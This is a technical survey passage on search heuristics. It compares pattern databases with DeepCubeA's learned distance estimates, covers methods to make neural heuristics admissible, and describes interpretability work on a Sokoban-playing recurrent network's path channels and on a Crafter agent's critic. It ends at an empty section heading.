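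In sliding-tile puzzles, pattern-database values for separate groups of tiles can be added, because each move shifts only one tile. Felner and colleagues divide the tiles of the 15-puzzle into a group of seven and a group of eight, with a table for each. Each table stores the fewest moves its own tiles must make to reach their places, ignoring moves by other tiles. Each move in a solution counts towards only one table, so the sum can't exceed the number of moves in the shortest solution. The Manhattan distance is the same heuristic with one tile per group.

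On 1,000 random positions whose shortest solutions averaged 52.6 moves, the two tables gave an average estimate of 45.6, compared with 36.9 for the Manhattan distance. The search generated about 37,000 positions with the tables and 401 million with the Manhattan distance. The remaining average error of seven moves comes largely from tiles in different groups blocking each other.

### DeepCubeA learns the distance for the whole puzzle

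DeepCubeA, the solver described in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2019), replaces pattern databases with a neural network. For the cube, the network takes the colors of the 54 stickers as input and estimates the number of moves to the solved state. The input doesn't mark which stickers belong to the same piece or which pieces are corners.

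Training starts from the solved cube and makes between 1 and 30 random moves. For each resulting state s, the program looks at the 12 states one move away and computes a target:

target(s) = 1 + the smallest J(s′) over all neighboring states s′

J is the network's own estimate, computed by a copy of the network that is updated only occasionally, except that J is fixed at 0 for the solved cube. Training moves the network's output closer to the target. At first, only states next to the goal have reliable targets. Once the network estimates those states correctly, states two moves away get reliable targets too, and accuracy spreads outward. This is value iteration without discounting, so the output is an estimate of h*. Training took 36 hours and 10 billion examples.

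The program that builds a pattern database also calculates distances outward from the goal, but its distances are exact and for a puzzle with some pieces ignored, whereas DeepCubeA approximates distances for the full puzzle. Its training does not require any simplification. If the network uses one, it is because simplifying helps a limited number of weights fit a very large number of states.

DeepCubeA solves puzzles with a weighted A* search that ranks states by λg + h, with λ = 0.6 for the cube. It expands 10,000 states at a time (20,000 for the tile puzzles) because graphics processors evaluate large batches efficiently. Agostinelli and colleagues compared it with optimal solvers that use pattern databases. For the cube they used Rokicki's solver, which combines very large tables with group theory, because a solver using Korf's tables solved only a few positions a day.

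| Puzzle | Heuristic | Shortest solution found | Average length | Positions generated | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, random | Tables | 100% | 20.67 | 2.05 million | 2.2 s | 182 GB |
| | Network | 60.3% | 21.50 | 6.62 million | 24 s | 0.06 GB |
| Cube, three hardest positions | Tables | 100% | 26 | 24.1 billion | 13,561 s | 182 GB |
| | Network | 100% | 26 | 5.33 million | 19 s | 0.06 GB |
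| 15-puzzle, random | Tables | 100% | 52.02 | 32,200 | 0.002 s | 8.51 GB |
| | Network | 99.4% | 52.03 | 3.85 million | 10 s | 0.06 GB |
| 15-puzzle, 17 hardest positions | Tables | 100% | 80 | 15.3 million | 1 s | 8.51 GB |
| | Network | 17.6% | 82.82 | 27.6 million | 69 s | 0.06 GB |
| 24-puzzle, random | Tables | 100% | 89.41 | 81.9 billion | 4,240 s | 1.86 GB |
| | Network | 97.0% | 89.49 | 6.44 million | 19 s | 0.08 GB |

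(The cube solutions are longer than Korf's because Agostinelli and colleagues count a half turn as two moves, while Korf counts it as one.)

The number of positions generated is a poor measure of how good the network's estimates are. A 52-move solution to the 15-puzzle takes at least 52 rounds of search. With 20,000 states per round and about three moves from each, those rounds generate about 3 million positions, most of the 3.85 million in the table. The optimal solvers also have to prove that no shorter solution exists, which DeepCubeA does not do. Korf's program generated an average of 122 billion positions just to rule out solutions of 17 twists.

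The memory figures also depend on the implementation. Agostinelli and colleagues store the sliding-tile tables in a form that is faster to look up but takes more space, whereas Felner and colleagues stored their 15-puzzle tables in 0.58 GB. Korf's original three Rubik's cube tables took 82 MB, not much more than the network's 60 MB.

Comparing both heuristics in the same search is fairer. When Agostinelli and colleagues ran their weighted search with Korf's tables instead of the network, it generated more positions, took longer and found longer solutions, so the network's estimates guide this search better.

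### How often the network overestimates

A pattern database never overestimates the fewest moves needed to solve a puzzle, but the network sometimes does. Agostinelli and colleagues computed the true number for 100,000 cubes scrambled with 1 to 30 moves, and the network overestimated it for 33.2% of them. Only 2.6% of its estimates were more than one move too high, and the average overestimation was 0.24 moves. *Obtaining Approximately Admissible Heuristic Functions through Deep Reinforcement Learning and A\* Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network trained in a similar way on the 15-puzzle overestimated 71.37% of a million positions.

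The errors claim therefore fails for these networks if the proposed relaxation is one of the standard pattern databases. Approximation error explains the overestimates more simply. The computation claim remains open, because the networks could be computing the number of moves needed to solve the corners and adding a learned correction.

Overestimates this small need not make solutions longer. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, proved that plain A* returns a solution that exceeds the shortest one by at most the largest overestimate on a shortest path. Suppose the search stops with a solution of cost C, and the shortest one costs C*. If C is greater than C*, some state v on a shortest path is still waiting to be expanded, and the search has already found the cheapest route to it. A* preferred the finished solution to v, so

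C ≤ g(v) + h(v) = C* + (h(v) − h*(v))

The solutions to a given cube position either all have an even number of quarter turns or all have an odd number, so any solution that isn't the shortest is at least two moves longer. Plain A* would therefore still find a shortest solution if its heuristic overestimated by less than two moves.

Yet 39.7% of DeepCubeA's cube solutions were two or four moves too long. The search's weighting probably contributed more to this than the network did. Ranking states by 0.6g + h orders them the same way as g + h/0.6, so an exact estimate of 18 remaining moves counts as 30. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal Search with Neural Networks* that expanding states in batches can also cause the search to accept a solution too early.

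### Pushing the estimates down

Researchers who want guaranteed shortest solutions have tried to remove the overestimates. In 2021, Agostinelli and colleagues introduced a method that needs no knowledge of the puzzle. It starts with a lower bound of zero on the true cost of each state in a sample. It then adjusts the heuristic so that it doesn't exceed any of these bounds, and runs A* from the sampled states. These searches don't have to reach the goal. As long as the heuristic doesn't overestimate, every state that A* expands before finding a solution has a g + h no greater than the optimal cost, so these values provide a higher lower bound. The method repeats the adjustment and the searches until the bounds stop rising.

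This reduced the share of overestimated 15-puzzle positions from 71.37% to 0.0019%. The search then found a shortest solution for all 500 test positions of the 15-puzzle and all 500 of the 24-puzzle.

In *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, Sahay (2026) instead changes the training, working on much smaller puzzles. The method subtracts 0.1 from every target, penalizes overestimates 100 times as heavily as underestimates, and finally lowers all outputs by the largest overestimate found on a validation set. A standard network overestimated on 34% of the 8-puzzle test positions, while the corrected network overestimated on none.

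The correction made the search less efficient. On the 8-puzzle, A* expanded an average of 13.8 positions with the corrected network, 11.7 with the standard one and 17.5 with the Manhattan distance. On the 2 × 2 cube, the corrected network solved 58% of positions within 1,000 expansions and the standard network 74%. Sahay checked the cube estimates mostly against the number of scrambling moves, which can be greater than the length of the shortest solution, so this check could have missed some overestimates.

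Neither method gives a reason to think that the network solves a simplified problem. With Sahay's lowered targets for the 2 × 2 cube, each move adds 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to the target, so a network that fitted the targets perfectly would output 90% of the true cost everywhere. Its estimates would be admissible, and even consistent, without ignoring any piece of the cube. On the 8-puzzle, the method does include a relaxation, because the final estimate can't fall below the Manhattan distance, but Sahay added that bound by hand and the network didn't learn it.

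### Networks trained to copy a pattern database

Some networks reproduce a relaxation's values because researchers trained them on a pattern database in order to compress it. The standard way to compress such a table is to group its entries and keep only the lowest value in each group, which keeps the heuristic admissible but weakens it. A network the same size as the compressed table might weaken the heuristic less.

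Futuhi and Sturtevant trained networks on tables for the cube. Their network assigns a probability to each possible cost, and their loss function gives credit for probability placed on the correct value or on lower ones, with less credit the lower the value. A standard loss treats every wrong value alike. The results for two of the tables were:

| Table | Method | Average estimate | Entries overestimated | Size |
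|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight corners | Original table | 8.76 | none | 44 MB |
| | Network, standard loss | 8.76 | 0.2% | 1.9 MB |
| | Network, new loss | 8.76 | 0.00003% | 1.9 MB |
| | Grouped entries | 6.84 | none | 1.9 MB |
| Seven edges | Original table | 8.51 | none | 255 MB |
| | Network, standard loss | 8.44 | 1.4% | 3.8 MB |
| | Network, new loss | 7.45 | 0.002% | 3.8 MB |
| | Grouped entries | 6.83 | none | 3.7 MB |

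The network trained on the corners with the new loss overestimated about 26 of the 88 million entries. A search using this network generated fewer than half as many positions as one using the grouped table of the same size.

Li and colleagues removed the remaining overestimates from networks trained on sliding-tile tables. Because a table lists every abstract state, a program can check them all. One method adds up the network's probabilities from the lowest cost upward and returns the first cost at which the total reaches a threshold. A lower threshold gives lower estimates, so the program reduces it until no entry is overestimated. Another method trains a second network on the entries the first overestimates and uses the smaller of the two outputs.

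A* expanded about 102,000 positions per 15-puzzle with a pair of networks for each of the two tables, 857,000 with grouped tables of similar size, and 12,000 with the full tables. Because the networks were slow to evaluate, the search took roughly 3 seconds even with batching, about as long as with the grouped tables, while the search took 0.03 seconds with the full tables.

Apart from their copying errors, all of these networks satisfy the values claim and the errors claim by construction, because the researchers chose which pieces to ignore and gave the networks only the rest. The corner network is too small to store 88 million separate entries, so it must rely on some regularity in the costs. This shows that a small network can represent the cost of solving the corners almost perfectly. DeepCubeA's network, at about 60 MB, is some 30 times larger, so it is large enough to contain something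 similar.

### Has a network discovered the corners by itself?

No published study appears to show that a network trained only on the full cube or tile puzzle computes how many moves it takes to solve part of it. The nearest evidence comes from *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues, 2018), which examined solutions found by DeepCube, the predecessor of DeepCubeA. In one 30-move solution, DeepCube had assembled a 2 × 2 × 2 block by move 17. It also often made one move, then another, then undid the first, which changes a few pieces while leaving others in place.

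This pattern also made up 13.1% of all three-move sequences in DeepCubeA's solutions, compared with 9.2% in the optimal solver's. Because the optimal solver uses it too, the pattern must come partly from the cube itself. DeepCubeA also chose its moves using a search as well as the value network, so they are weak evidence of what the network computes. The 2 × 2 × 2 block mixes corners and edges, so if the network does use parts of the cube, they may not be the ones Korf chose.

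Research on internal representations has addressed different questions. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) studies world models, or internal representations of a system's state, in small Transformers trained on the cube. A network could represent where the pieces are without estimating how many moves it would take to solve a subset of them.

A result from Sudoku makes the idea more plausible. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that linear probes detected with perfect accuracy whether a digit was present in a row, column or box, while probes for the contents of single cells reached only 80% accuracy. Sudoku's rules apply to these groups of cells, and the network represented the groups more clearly than the individual cells. The cube's rules also create natural groups, since corners and edges never trade places.

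The cube suits a direct test because a researcher can change the corners and edges almost independently. Each corner arrangement occurs with about 490 billion edge arrangements. The researcher would first build a corner table that counts quarter turns, as DeepCubeA does, then take a scrambled cube and replace its corners with another arrangement that has the same corner cost. If the network uses only the cost of solving the corners and whatever it computes about the edges, its output should stay the same. The true cost of solving the whole cube will often change, because it depends on how the corners and edges interact, so an accurate network's output should change too.

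The network's activations allow a more precise test. A probe trained to predict the corner cost from them would show whether they contain that information, if the probe passes the usual controls. The researcher would then copy the activations that seem to represent the corner cost from the network's run on one cube into its run on another. Copying from a cube with the same corner cost should have no effect, while a higher corner cost should raise the output if the estimate depends on the corners. The researcher would repeat the test with random groups of corners and edges for comparison.

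Tile puzzles make this harder because their rules don't divide the tiles into groups. There are 6,435 ways to choose seven of the 15 tiles, so the researcher would have to choose the groups using one set of positions and test them on another.

Researchers could test whether the probes and swaps can find a known sub-pattern by training a network on the full cube to output the largest of Korf's three table values. That network should represent, in some form, the number of moves needed to solve the corners, at least for cubes on which the corner table gives the largest value. If the probes and swaps cannot find it there, their failure to find it in DeepCubeA would be little evidence that it is absent.

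*The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes a successor to DeepCubeA whose networks can take the goal as an input, which allows another test. A goal can be a set of states, so a researcher could define one as "all corners solved, edges anywhere". The minimum number of moves from a given state to that goal is the state's entry in the corner table. A network that estimated this number accurately, without having trained on goals of this kind, would have learned something about the corners as a separate problem. The researcher would still need the swap experiment to tell whether the network uses that estimate when the goal is to solve the whole cube.

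## A recurrent network that plays Sokoban

Rubik's cube networks estimate distances well, but nobody has shown how they compute them. For a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, researchers have traced much of the computation down to individual weights. The network proposes routes for the boxes and then corrects them. The researchers suggest that its critic computes the value by counting the squares on those routes. That would make the critic's value similar to h_FF, the length of a plan for a simplified problem.

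### The game and the network

A Sokoban level has walls, boxes and one target per box, and the agent must get every box onto a target. The agent moves one square at a time and pushes a box one square by walking into it, provided the square beyond the box is free. It cannot pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner can therefore never be moved, and a single careless push can make a level unsolvable.

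Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, introduced a network for such problems called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). To test whether an agent could learn to plan with no planning algorithm built in, they built the network from general-purpose components for images and sequences and trained it with reinforcement learning. The usual alternative is to run a search program outside the network. For comparison, Racanière, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate value network on Sokoban and used it to score positions in a tree search that had a perfect model of the game. The DRC has no such search, so any planning must happen in its activations.

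The most studied versions have three layers of memory with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. In every layer, small filters called kernels compute a square's new numbers from those in the 3 × 3 block around it. Information therefore travels about one square per layer, apart from a shortcut that spreads averages and maxima over the whole board. The memory carries over from one move to the next. After the third tick, a small network computes the policy and the critic's value from the last layer.

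Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC with 1.29 million parameters for two billion steps on levels with four boxes. The agent loses 0.1 for every step. It gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. The discount factor is 0.97. If one box is left and the agent will finish in n steps, the correct value is

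V = 11γ^(n−1) − 0.1(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ)

This is about 7.5 for n = 10 and 2.6 for n = 30. About three quarters of the drop comes from discounting the final reward and the rest from the step penalty. An accurate critic must therefore estimate how many steps remain, even though the penalty per step is small.

The trained network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. Adding six "thinking steps" at the start, during which the network keeps receiving the same board and the game ignores its moves, raised the medium score to 81.3%. Extra time can only help if the network hasn't finished its computation when it would normally make its first move.

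### A plan in the form of a map

Bush and colleagues looked for that unfinished work in a DRC of their own, which they trained for 250 million steps with a step penalty of only 0.01. For every square, they trained one probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe chose among up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so nobody can read it off the board.

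The table shows macro F1, a score that averages accuracy over the five answers and is 1 for a perfect probe. The activations come from the second layer.

| What the probe predicts | Activations, one square | Board, one square | Activations, 3 × 3 squares | Board, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Direction of the agent's approach | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

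Probes on the raw board improved a great deal when they were also given the neighboring squares, but probes on the activations improved very little. So the network stores its prediction for each square at that square's own position in the grid.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead holds its plan as a list of moves. They trained much larger probes to predict each of the agent's next ten actions, but these did only slightly better than probes trained on the board itself. The plan seems to be a map of arrows that leaves out the order of the moves. This is a simplification, because the order of the pushes often decides whether a Sokoban level is solvable.

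To test whether the arrows affect behavior, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then edited the activations, adding the vector that the probe associates with "never" to the squares of the short route and the vector for the correct direction to the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long walk and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random vectors of similar size had success rates of 28% to 34% in the walking levels and 4% to 32% in the box-pushing levels.

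Those levels were simple and purpose-built. On hard benchmark levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that similar edits changed a box's direction as intended only 49% of the time. The rate was 82.5% when success required only that an edit could produce at least one of the other directions without causing an obvious dead end. Edits tended to fail when they would push a box against a wall that the box later had to leave.

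### First drafts and corrections

Bush and colleagues watched the map of arrows change from tick to tick. In one level, the arrows at first showed a box being pushed down into a corridor and then right to a target. This was the shortest route, but it could not work. To push the box right, the agent would have to stand to its left, and the box would block the way there. The box would also cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappeared and arrows along a longer route replaced them.

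In all five examples of this kind, the first draft traced a short route from box to target, but the agent could not get into position to push or would shut itself out. In five other levels, the first draft sent two boxes to the same target. In one of these, the conflict lasted three ticks before one box got a new route to a different target. This was the right box to reroute because the other could not reach any other target.

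The network even produced routes on boards from which the researchers had removed the agent. Nothing can push a box on such a board, but the arrows still connected boxes to targets. In some cases the routes faded after many steps.

When the researchers put a new wall across a planned route during play, the arrows moved to another route within a few steps. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the draft switched to it in three of the five examples and kept the longer route in the other two. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones. A planner recomputes its heuristic in every state, so the heuristic would reflect the shortcut at once.

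These are all hand-picked examples from hand-made levels, so they show what can happen but not how often. A more systematic test used levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor, and a second target at the entrance with a box right beside it. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a quick reward but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra thinking steps when the corridor had length 2, but needed three steps to do so when it had length 14. More distant consequences of a push seem to take longer to reach the draft.

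The agent sometimes gains this time by walking in circles before it touches a box, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early loops. The draft was also less accurate when a loop began than at comparable moments in other levels, and it improved faster during loops.

### Path channels

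Probes located this map only roughly. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 memory channels of the 2024 network and found that the arrows are visible in single channels, without any probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

The researchers counted 20 channels for box movements, 10 for the agent's own movements and 29 that combine several directions, and called these 59 the path channels. The other 37 mostly represent the next move or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, while long-term channels cover steps further ahead. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

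To check this division, the researchers erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. The test removes only memory, so a channel that is important within a single step could look dispensable.

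They also edited channels directly to change the agent's next action. The probe results in this table are the best-case scores from the 2024 paper.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Box and agent movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement channels | 53.2% |
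| Agent direction probe | 20.7% |

Editing the channels works only slightly better than editing with the probe for boxes, but much better for the agent's own moves. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so an edit based on it changes channels that have no effect on the move. A probe can therefore find the right information but identify the wrong channels to edit. The agent channels still score low because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included pushes.

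### How a route grows and how it dies

With the plan visible in single channels, the researchers could read from the weights how the network builds it.

1. **Start.** Kernels that respond to the colors on the board activate a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. **Extension.** Other kernels copy an activation to the next square along the same direction. They work forward from boxes and backward from targets, so the two ends of a route grow towards each other. Separate kernels allow a turn, but they are weaker, so a route usually runs straight until something stops it.
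3. **Stopping.** Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative values, which keep a route from running past its end or into an obstacle.
4. **Pruning.** The extension kernels copy negative values as well as positive ones. If a route runs into a dead end, the negative value at the obstacle spreads back along it and erases the last part.
5. **Competition.** Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square. The strongest one wins, and the alternatives fade. Only short-term channels compete, so plans for later survive.

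One large level shows the steps working together. The network extended a route backward from the target to a junction where the route could go straight or turn. It went straight first because the kernels that extend a route straight are stronger than those that turn it. The route then hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative values spread back from the second wall to the junction and weakened the choice to go straight. The route then grew along the other branch until it met the part growing from the box.

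The researchers repeated this run but forced the values at the second wall to be positive. The route did not retreat, and the final plan went straight through the wall. Changing the sign of a few activations had made the network draft a plan for a relaxed problem in which that wall is missing. At least this constraint therefore reaches the draft as a separate signal, which can be switched off while the rest of the planning continues.

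They then looked in 512 levels for moments when a route's activation fell by more than half right after a neighboring square turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The lower figure is expected, because negative values in short-term channels also come from the competition between directions.

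Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same pattern of competition. In the main network, the competition emerged after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through its training.

The description doesn't yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen route for no apparent reason. It also covers only the DRC. A probe found box directions in an ordinary image network trained on the same levels, with an F1 of 84.5%, but that network has no memory and must work out its plan again at every step.

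### The draft and the standard heuristic

Search programs for Sokoban often use a heuristic based on the distance from boxes to targets. The simplest version adds up the Manhattan distance from each box to its nearest target. Taufeeque and colleagues used it in 2024 to compute optimal solutions with A*. A better version assigns each box its own target so that the total distance is as small as possible. Both are admissible, because a push moves one box by one square. Both ignore how boxes block one another and how far the agent walks between pushes.

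Suppose box A is 2 squares from target 1 and 5 from target 2, and box B is 3 squares from target 1 and 8 from target 2. The nearest-target version assigns both boxes to target 1 and returns 2 + 3 = 5. Matching assigns box A to target 2 and box B to target 1, and returns 5 + 3 = 8. The drafts that first sent two boxes to one target and then redirected one of them changed in a similar way, from the first kind of estimate to the second.

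The next table compares the constraints each heuristic drops with those missing from the network's first drafts. In the delete relaxation, once a square is free, it stays free.

| Constraint | Nearest target | Matching | Delete relaxation | First draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes can't pass through walls | ignored | ignored | kept | kept, but dead ends register late |
| A target holds only one box | ignored | kept | ignored | sometimes ignored |
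| The agent must get behind the box | ignored | ignored | kept | sometimes ignored |
| A box that has moved can block the way | ignored | ignored | ignored | sometimes ignored |

The tempting corridor route would be a valid plan in the delete relaxation, because the corridor would remain free after the box entered it, so the agent could walk through the box and push it from the other side. But the network could still draft routes on boards without an agent, which is evidence against the delete relaxation. Every push requires the agent to stand next to the box, so without an agent even the relaxed problem has no solution. The distance heuristics don't depend on the agent. Of the simplifications in the table, the first draft looks most like the one in which each box travels alone to a target, around walls, with no agent pushing it.

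The agent accounts for most of the missing constraints over the following ticks and steps, but it never accounts for some. The 2024 paper shows a rare case in which the agent keeps pushing one box onto a target, removing it and pushing another onto the same target until time runs out.

A less interesting explanation is that the network may drop no constraints and simply be slow, because a fact about one part of the board needs several layers to affect another part. A planner that uses a relaxation, by contrast, drops the same constraint in every state and never restores it. In the corridor levels, the time the agent needed grew with the corridor's length, although the constraint was the same in all of them, which fits slow propagation better than a fixed simplification. Both explanations could be true, though, since a half-finished computation that treats each box separately solves a simpler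 problem until it accounts for how the boxes interact.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the number of thinking steps the network needed on a level with the number of states A* expanded on it. The correlation was weak, which they took as a sign that the network uses a different heuristic from A*. This is limited evidence, because the network extends many routes at once while A* expands states one by one, so their workloads could differ even if they used the same heuristic.

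### Strong activation does not mean a short route

The discussion so far concerns the network's plan, which is separate from its value function. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer (a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning) and make two claims about its value function.

First, the path channels resemble Q-values. A path channel holds a number for each square and direction. Targets produce positive numbers and obstacles produce negative ones. Both spread along routes, and where routes conflict, the network picks the one with the highest number. The channels are also similar in form to h_max and h_add, which assign one number to each fact.

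However, the numbers in those heuristics grow with every step of a route, while the activations in the path channels don't. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a discount, a long route should have a lower value than a short one, but once finished it can be just as strongly active. The network usually picks the shorter route because routes grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one normally connects first and suppresses the longer one.

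The researchers tested this with a level that has two routes from a box to its target, of lengths 13 and 7. They set the starting activations so that each route was complete except for its last two squares. The network chose the longer route because its final stretch was straight and the straight-line kernels are stronger. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the network chose the short one. The choice depended on how soon and how strongly a route connected, and total length had no effect.

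This rules out a simple version of the computation claim, in which the path channels hold each square's cost to the goal, as in a table of relaxed costs. It also fits an earlier negative result. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the critic's output from single squares, then checked by eye whether the probes picked up the values of competing routes. They found no such pattern, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not compare the values of complete plans.

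The timing does have a counterpart in h_FF, where the planner adds facts in layers and a nearby goal appears sooner than a distant one. In both cases, things that are farther apart take more rounds to connect. The network grows its routes from both ends at once, and it can later withdraw a choice, which is never necessary in the backward pass of h_FF.

### Does the critic count squares?

The second claim is about the critic, whose output has to reflect the number of steps left. The path activations do not encode the length of a route, but it is easy to get by adding up the marked squares in the map of arrows. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the critic "likely counts how many squares are active in the path channels".

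If they are right, the value is the length of a drafted plan, just as h_FF is the length of a relaxed one. This is a hypothesis, and the word "likely" is theirs. The evidence comes from the 2024 probes for the critic's output:

| Input to the probe | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| All squares | 97.7–99.7% |
| The average of each channel over the board | 95.2–99.5% |
| A single square | 41.0–79.2% |

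The first row proves little, since the critic computes its output from the last layer's activations and a probe on all of them should come close. The second row is more informative because averaging discards position and keeps only each channel's overall activity. On a board of fixed size, this is a count multiplied by a constant, so almost all of the critic's output can be predicted from totals.

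But they may not be totals of path squares. The number of boxes still off target also strongly affects the value, and the researchers describe one channel that marks exactly those boxes and targets. They write that one square of another channel seems to track either the value or the time elapsed. A critic that combined the number of unplaced boxes with elapsed time might predict reward quite well without using the plan. The probes cannot rule this out, because all these quantities change together as a level progresses.

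To test the hypothesis, a researcher could edit the path channels to lengthen a planned route by a few squares, leave the board unchanged, and measure how far the critic's value falls. With one box left, the reward formula implies that each extra step should lower the value by about 0.32 when ten steps remain and by about 0.18 when thirty remain. If the critic counts squares, its value should fall by roughly these amounts for each square added. Edits of the same size to other channels would serve as a control.

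The edit should last for only one step, because an edit that forced the agent to take the long way would lower the true value, and any accurate critic's estimate would fall too. In the 2024 experiments, the network returned to a better route after a brief edit on a nearly empty level. A value that dropped during the edit and recovered afterwards would therefore depend on the draft plan rather than the route the agent eventually takes.

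The tempting corridor levels allow a test without any editing. The first draft there is a complete route that is too short, so a critic that counts squares should start out too optimistic. Its value should then fall during the thinking steps, when the longer route replaces the short one. The test needs complete drafts because an unfinished route also has too few squares, and an optimistic early value could then mean only that the network had not finished.

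Levels in which two boxes travel along the same corridor in the same direction might reveal a more specific error. Pushing both boxes through four squares takes eight pushes, but a pure count of the squares on the route would give only four, as if one push could move both boxes. The delete relaxation does not make this error, because it represents each box's position as a separate fact. The network might avoid it by marking the second passage in its long-term channels, so the size of the error would also show which channels the critic uses.

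Even if all these tests succeeded, the critic would resemble h_FF more in its method than in its errors. The delete relaxation never accounts for a box blocking the way, so h_FF can remain too low however long the planner runs. The network's draft usually becomes a plan that the agent carries out, and its length is then the cost of a real solution, which is never below the true cost. The critic would make a relaxation's errors only while the draft still contained a route that cannot work, mostly in the first few steps of a level.

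## The critic of an agent in the survival game Crafter

Researchers traced the Sokoban network's plan in detail but examined its critic only briefly. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a critic directly. They trained an agent on the survival game Crafter, changed one part of its observation at a time, and recorded how the critic's value changed. The value falls as the agent collects items, as it would if it tracked the number of goals remaining. A diamond raises the value mainly when the agent has the tool to mine it. Either a heuristic from a simplified problem or a full model of the game could produce both results.

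### The game and the agent

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. Every episode takes place on a new random map of 64 × 64 squares, and the agent sees a 9 × 7 window of it. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters, and has to eat, drink and sleep to stay healthy. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a stone sword and eating a cow. Each earns a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes it in an episode and nothing after that. The agent also loses 0.1 reward for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every point recovered.

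Many achievements have prerequisites, and the longest chain leads to the diamond. The agent needs wood to place a table, and a table to make a wood pickaxe. With the wood pickaxe it can mine stone and coal. It needs stone to make a furnace and a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron. The agent can then make an iron pickaxe from wood, coal and iron when it is next to a table and a furnace. Only the iron pickaxe can mine a diamond.

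Naderi and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a much faster version of Crafter from *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024). They trained the agent using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together, and set the discount factor to 0.99. After 10 billion steps, the agent earned most achievements in nearly every episode. The exceptions were eating a ripe plant, which it did in about a fifth of episodes, and collecting a diamond, which it did in 35.0% of 10,000 test episodes.

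The critic's input is a list of 1,345 numbers. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) breaks the list down into 1,323 numbers for the visible map, 12 for the inventory, and 10 for health, food, drink, energy, direction, light and sleep. None records which achievements the agent has already earned, and this agent has no memory of earlier steps. The critic therefore has to estimate the remaining reward from the current input.

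### Ranking edited states

Naderi and colleagues call their method an expected ordering. They take a real state, make several copies that differ in one or two details, and use the game's rules to predict how the critic should rank the copies by value. The score is the share of states in which the critic's ranking matches the prediction.

Software testers use the same idea, called metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output nobody knows. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues) applied it to trained policies. It made a state easier, for example by removing an obstacle, and looked for policies that succeeded in the hard version but failed in the easy one. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) showed how to construct such tests automatically for planning problems. Satisfying these relations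 is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, as *Gimitest* (2026) notes. For example, a critic can rank four states correctly and still give all of them the wrong value.

The score also ignores the size of the gap between two values, which can matter a great deal. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), the critic of a different agent correctly ranked 57% of 195 pairs of next states, but 71% of the quarter with the largest gaps. In Crafter, requiring a gap of at least 0.00001 left the diamond score unchanged, but that threshold is very low.

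### Counting the goals that remain

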